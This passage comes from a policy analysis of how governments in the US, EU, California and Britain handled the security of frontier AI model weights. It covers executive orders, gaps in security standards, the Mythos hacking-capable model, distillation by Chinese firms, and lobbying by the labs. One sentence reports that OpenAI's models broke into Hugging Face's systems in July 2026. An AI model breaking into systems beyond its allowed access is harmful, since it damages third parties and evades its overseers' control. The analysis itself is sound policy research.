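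The same administration later moved partway back, which the change of president cannot explain. Executive Order 14409 restored government review of models before release, in a voluntary form, 17 months after Trump revoked Biden's order, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, described the administration as trying to keep its deregulatory approach while facing new cyber risks. Trump's order did not restore the requirement that labs report how they protect their model weights.

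People inside the administration also disagreed. According to the lobbying firm BGR, Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The signed order reduced the maximum time the government could have with an unreleased model from the draft's 90 days to 30. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought the order was otherwise much the same as the earlier drafts.

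*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that people who favour fast AI development were still in charge. A month later, after the Commerce Department imposed and then lifted controls on Anthropic's models, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile.

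Changes of government explain less elsewhere. In California, the same governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to protect model weights and signed a disclosure law a year later. Britain's new government promised binding rules for frontier developers in 2024 but had published no bill by December 2026.

### Missing standards

A government that wants to require good security needs some way to say what good security is. Mitch and colleagues took the 126 measures that RAND's 2024 study lists for SL2 to SL4 and compared them with five existing documents. These were NIST's catalogue of security controls, an international information security standard (ISO/IEC 27002), CISA's cybersecurity goals, the NSA centre's 2024 guidance on deploying AI, and the payment card industry's rules. Several measures had no explicit standard in any of them. The researchers published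 the most critical gaps, which include the following:

| Area | Measures without a detailed standard |
|---|---|
| Storage of weights | Monitoring of interactions with the weights; confidential computing |
| Hardware | Continuing checks for compromise on every device with access |
| Monitoring | Convincing decoy systems to expose intruders; monitoring systems that most employees cannot reach |
| Testing | Software that repeatedly tries to copy the weights out; teams that periodically attempt a theft |
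| Company policy | Vetting of investors; priority for preventing leaks over other goals; four independent layers of security |

Many of these gaps are in new fields. For example, some new AI chips supported confidential computing, but nobody had used it at the scale needed to train and run frontier models. If a regulator had required it in 2025, labs might not have been able to comply. The comparison also left out SL5, which relies even more on unproven methods.

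Other gaps are easier to close. A standard for vetting a lab's investors could have started from the rules the US government has long used to check companies with classified contracts for foreign ownership. Those rules were not among the five documents.

The lack of standards held back some measures. RAND's design for a regulator relies on standards that NIST had not yet written, and Biden's order on federal land directed officials to choose from whatever standards were available. NIST works by consultation and consensus, which can be slow. It has begun a pilot project to publish early drafts sooner, though Mitch and colleagues warn that haste could lock in practices before anyone knows which are best.

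Lawmakers can require a result in general terms and leave the details for later. The EU required "adequate" protection, and the California bill that Newsom vetoed would have required "reasonable" protection. Mitch and colleagues suggested that the government could use RAND's security levels for its suppliers until NIST's standards were ready. The EU's experts could also have used RAND's levels, but they dropped SL3 from the final Code of Practice.

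Officials who rejected strict measures usually gave reasons other than missing standards. Newsom objected mainly to which models the California bill covered, and the Commerce Department said that the AI Diffusion Rule would burden companies. Missing standards better explain why wording was vague and implementation slow than why there was no legal duty. The lack of a duty may also delay standards, because an agency has less reason to hurry a standard that no law uses.

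### Mythos and distillation

Anthropic disclosed in spring 2026 that its Mythos Preview model was too good at hacking to release publicly. Federal policy began to change within weeks, and Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to the model. Axios reported that by early May the White House and its National Security Council were negotiating with the leading labs, which wanted to get AI tools to network defenders. These reports are much stronger evidence of a link between the model and the June order than the timing alone.

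The federal response, however, mostly concerned what models could do to other people's computers, who could use them, and who was copying them through their outputs:

| Date | Measure | Main concern | Protection of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Sections 6601 and 1513 | Theft by states; security of defence suppliers | A main subject |
| 23 April 2026 | White House memorandum on distillation | Chinese companies copying American models | Not its subject |
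| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Models' hacking abilities; software flaws | No requirement for labs |
| 5 June 2026 | NSPM-11 | AI for defence and intelligence | Optional partnerships with labs |
| 12 June 2026 | Export directive to Anthropic | Foreign access to two models | No requirement |
| September 2026 | Advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI | Distillation | Not its subject |

The two federal provisions that dealt most directly with stolen weights became law months before the Mythos disclosure, and the EU's duty and California's disclosure law are older still, so Mythos cannot have caused any of them. NSPM-11 is a partial exception, because it ordered agencies to seek partnerships with labs to protect the most advanced AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* quotes the memorandum's call for "rigorous security", but that call concerns AI systems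 used across the government's national security agencies.

Anthropic's security lapses that spring gave officials a reason to look at how well labs protect themselves. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in April an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, on the day Anthropic began its limited release. In March a misconfigured website system had revealed information about the model early, and the company had accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. Nobody is reported to have taken any model weights, but the lapses were public evidence of weak controls at the company whose model had just alarmed Washington. Even so, the June order required no lab to improve its security.

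Distillation quickly drew a different kind of response. In February 2026, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distillation. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act followed on 15 April, and Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that a House committee advanced it a week later. The bill would require assessments of attempts to extract models and a public list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them.

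On 23 April the White House science office promised to share information with the labs and help them coordinate their defences against distillation. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called this the first major American response to the companies' complaints. In October, Johnson (2026) reported on a proposal for NIST to help counter distillation in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

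Governments probably moved faster on distillation than on the theft of weights because labs could detect and count distillation in their own records. There was no comparable public evidence that a state had stolen a frontier model's weights. It probably also helped that sanctions for distillation would fall on foreign companies, whereas a duty to protect weights would fall on the labs that were complaining.

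### What the companies asked for

The labs mostly asked for help, and they got only some of what they wanted. After they complained about distillation, they got a memorandum and a detailed advisory. OpenAI expressed interest in federal land in 2025 and joined the Ohio data centre project a year later. Anthropic asked for faster clearances in 2025, but no special route for labs had appeared by December 2026. It had also asked for technical standards on confidential computing, one of the gaps that Mitch and colleagues found.

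Companies also tried to limit the government's review of unreleased models. BGR reports that some industry officials wanted to cut the 90-day period in the May draft to 14 days. Cooksey said the industry still feared the voluntary system would become compulsory.

According to Semafor, the White House later talked with OpenAI and Anthropic about a framework for assessing models' cyber risks but did not plan to publish the details. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October and called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The secrecy makes it hard to tell what the two companies asked for or obtained.

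The labs do not oppose all mandates. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company published *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which says that governments should require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. Supporting a requirement in principle is easier than accepting a particular security level, inspector and fine. The statement still goes well beyond the voluntary partnership that OpenAI had proposed in 2025, but it came too late to explain most of the American decisions.

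People who want a mandate argue mainly from incentives. Labs are racing each other, so they may see security as something that slows them down, and a lab that expects its rivals to neglect security has a reason to do the same. Mitch and colleagues cite former employees who said this had made frontier labs lax about security. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 30 November 2026) says the government must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to them as a business decision.

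Opponents answer that labs already have strong reasons to protect their property and reputations, and the money and expertise to do so. They can also point out that AI, unlike nuclear power, has little precedent for a company's security failure causing great harm to society. Officials may lack the expertise to keep strict rules up to date, and companies that had no part in writing the rules may do only enough to pass an inspection.

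The argument that self-interest will lead labs to secure themselves is weakest for attacks by states, since labs with all these incentives were still at about SL3 in December 2026. The worry that regulation will lead to box-ticking applies more to a long list of required controls than to a required result that government specialists test by trying to break in.

The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues for government involvement on different grounds, that companies cannot secure their unreleased models alone. If that is right, requiring labs to withstand attacks by states without government help would penalise them for failing at something they could not do. Such a mandate would need to come with the threat information, testing and vetting that the milder proposals recommend.

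### Evidence that the proposals had influence

The clearest evidence of influence is in Europe, where the Code of Practice names RAND's 2024 study. In the United States, the two bills for an NSA playbook described a research centre much like the ones RAND runs, and NIST invited people who had written proposed SL3 and SL5 standards to speak at a workshop while its officials were developing their own standards. The documented origin of California's SB 53 is the report of the governor's expert group, not the proposals from think tanks and labs.

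The House playbook bill may also have borrowed from the labs. According to the summary in Congress Docket's *To direct the Director of the National Security Agency to develop strategies*, the bill's definition of the AI that the NSA should help to protect lists dangerous abilities that include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, persuasion and acting autonomously. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, tracked the same four categories. But similar lists were common in writing on AI safety by 2025, so the drafters could have found the categories elsewhere.

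Ideas also moved from government to the think tanks. Jason Matheny, who co-wrote RAND's 2023 interim study, had worked in Biden's White House before joining RAND. Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, reviewed the 2025 report by Mitch and colleagues before publication. That report's top threshold matches the one in Biden's 2023 order.

For several other measures, only timing and resemblance suggest a link between the recommendation and the policy. IAPS argued for government intervention in a March 2026 memo, which its *AI Distillation Attacks* follows up, and the White House acted a month after the memo. Rosen and Covino asked for NSA partnerships with labs in May, and NSPM-11 ordered partnerships in June. But the companies' complaints and the Mythos disclosure could have led officials to the same ideas, and work on NSPM-11 may have begun before May.

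It is harder to tell whether the report by Mitch and colleagues influenced the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which shares several of its ideas. The plan came out before the report was finished, but the researchers had interviewed people from the federal government and the AI industry between January and March of that year. Either side could have picked up ideas from the other in those interviews.
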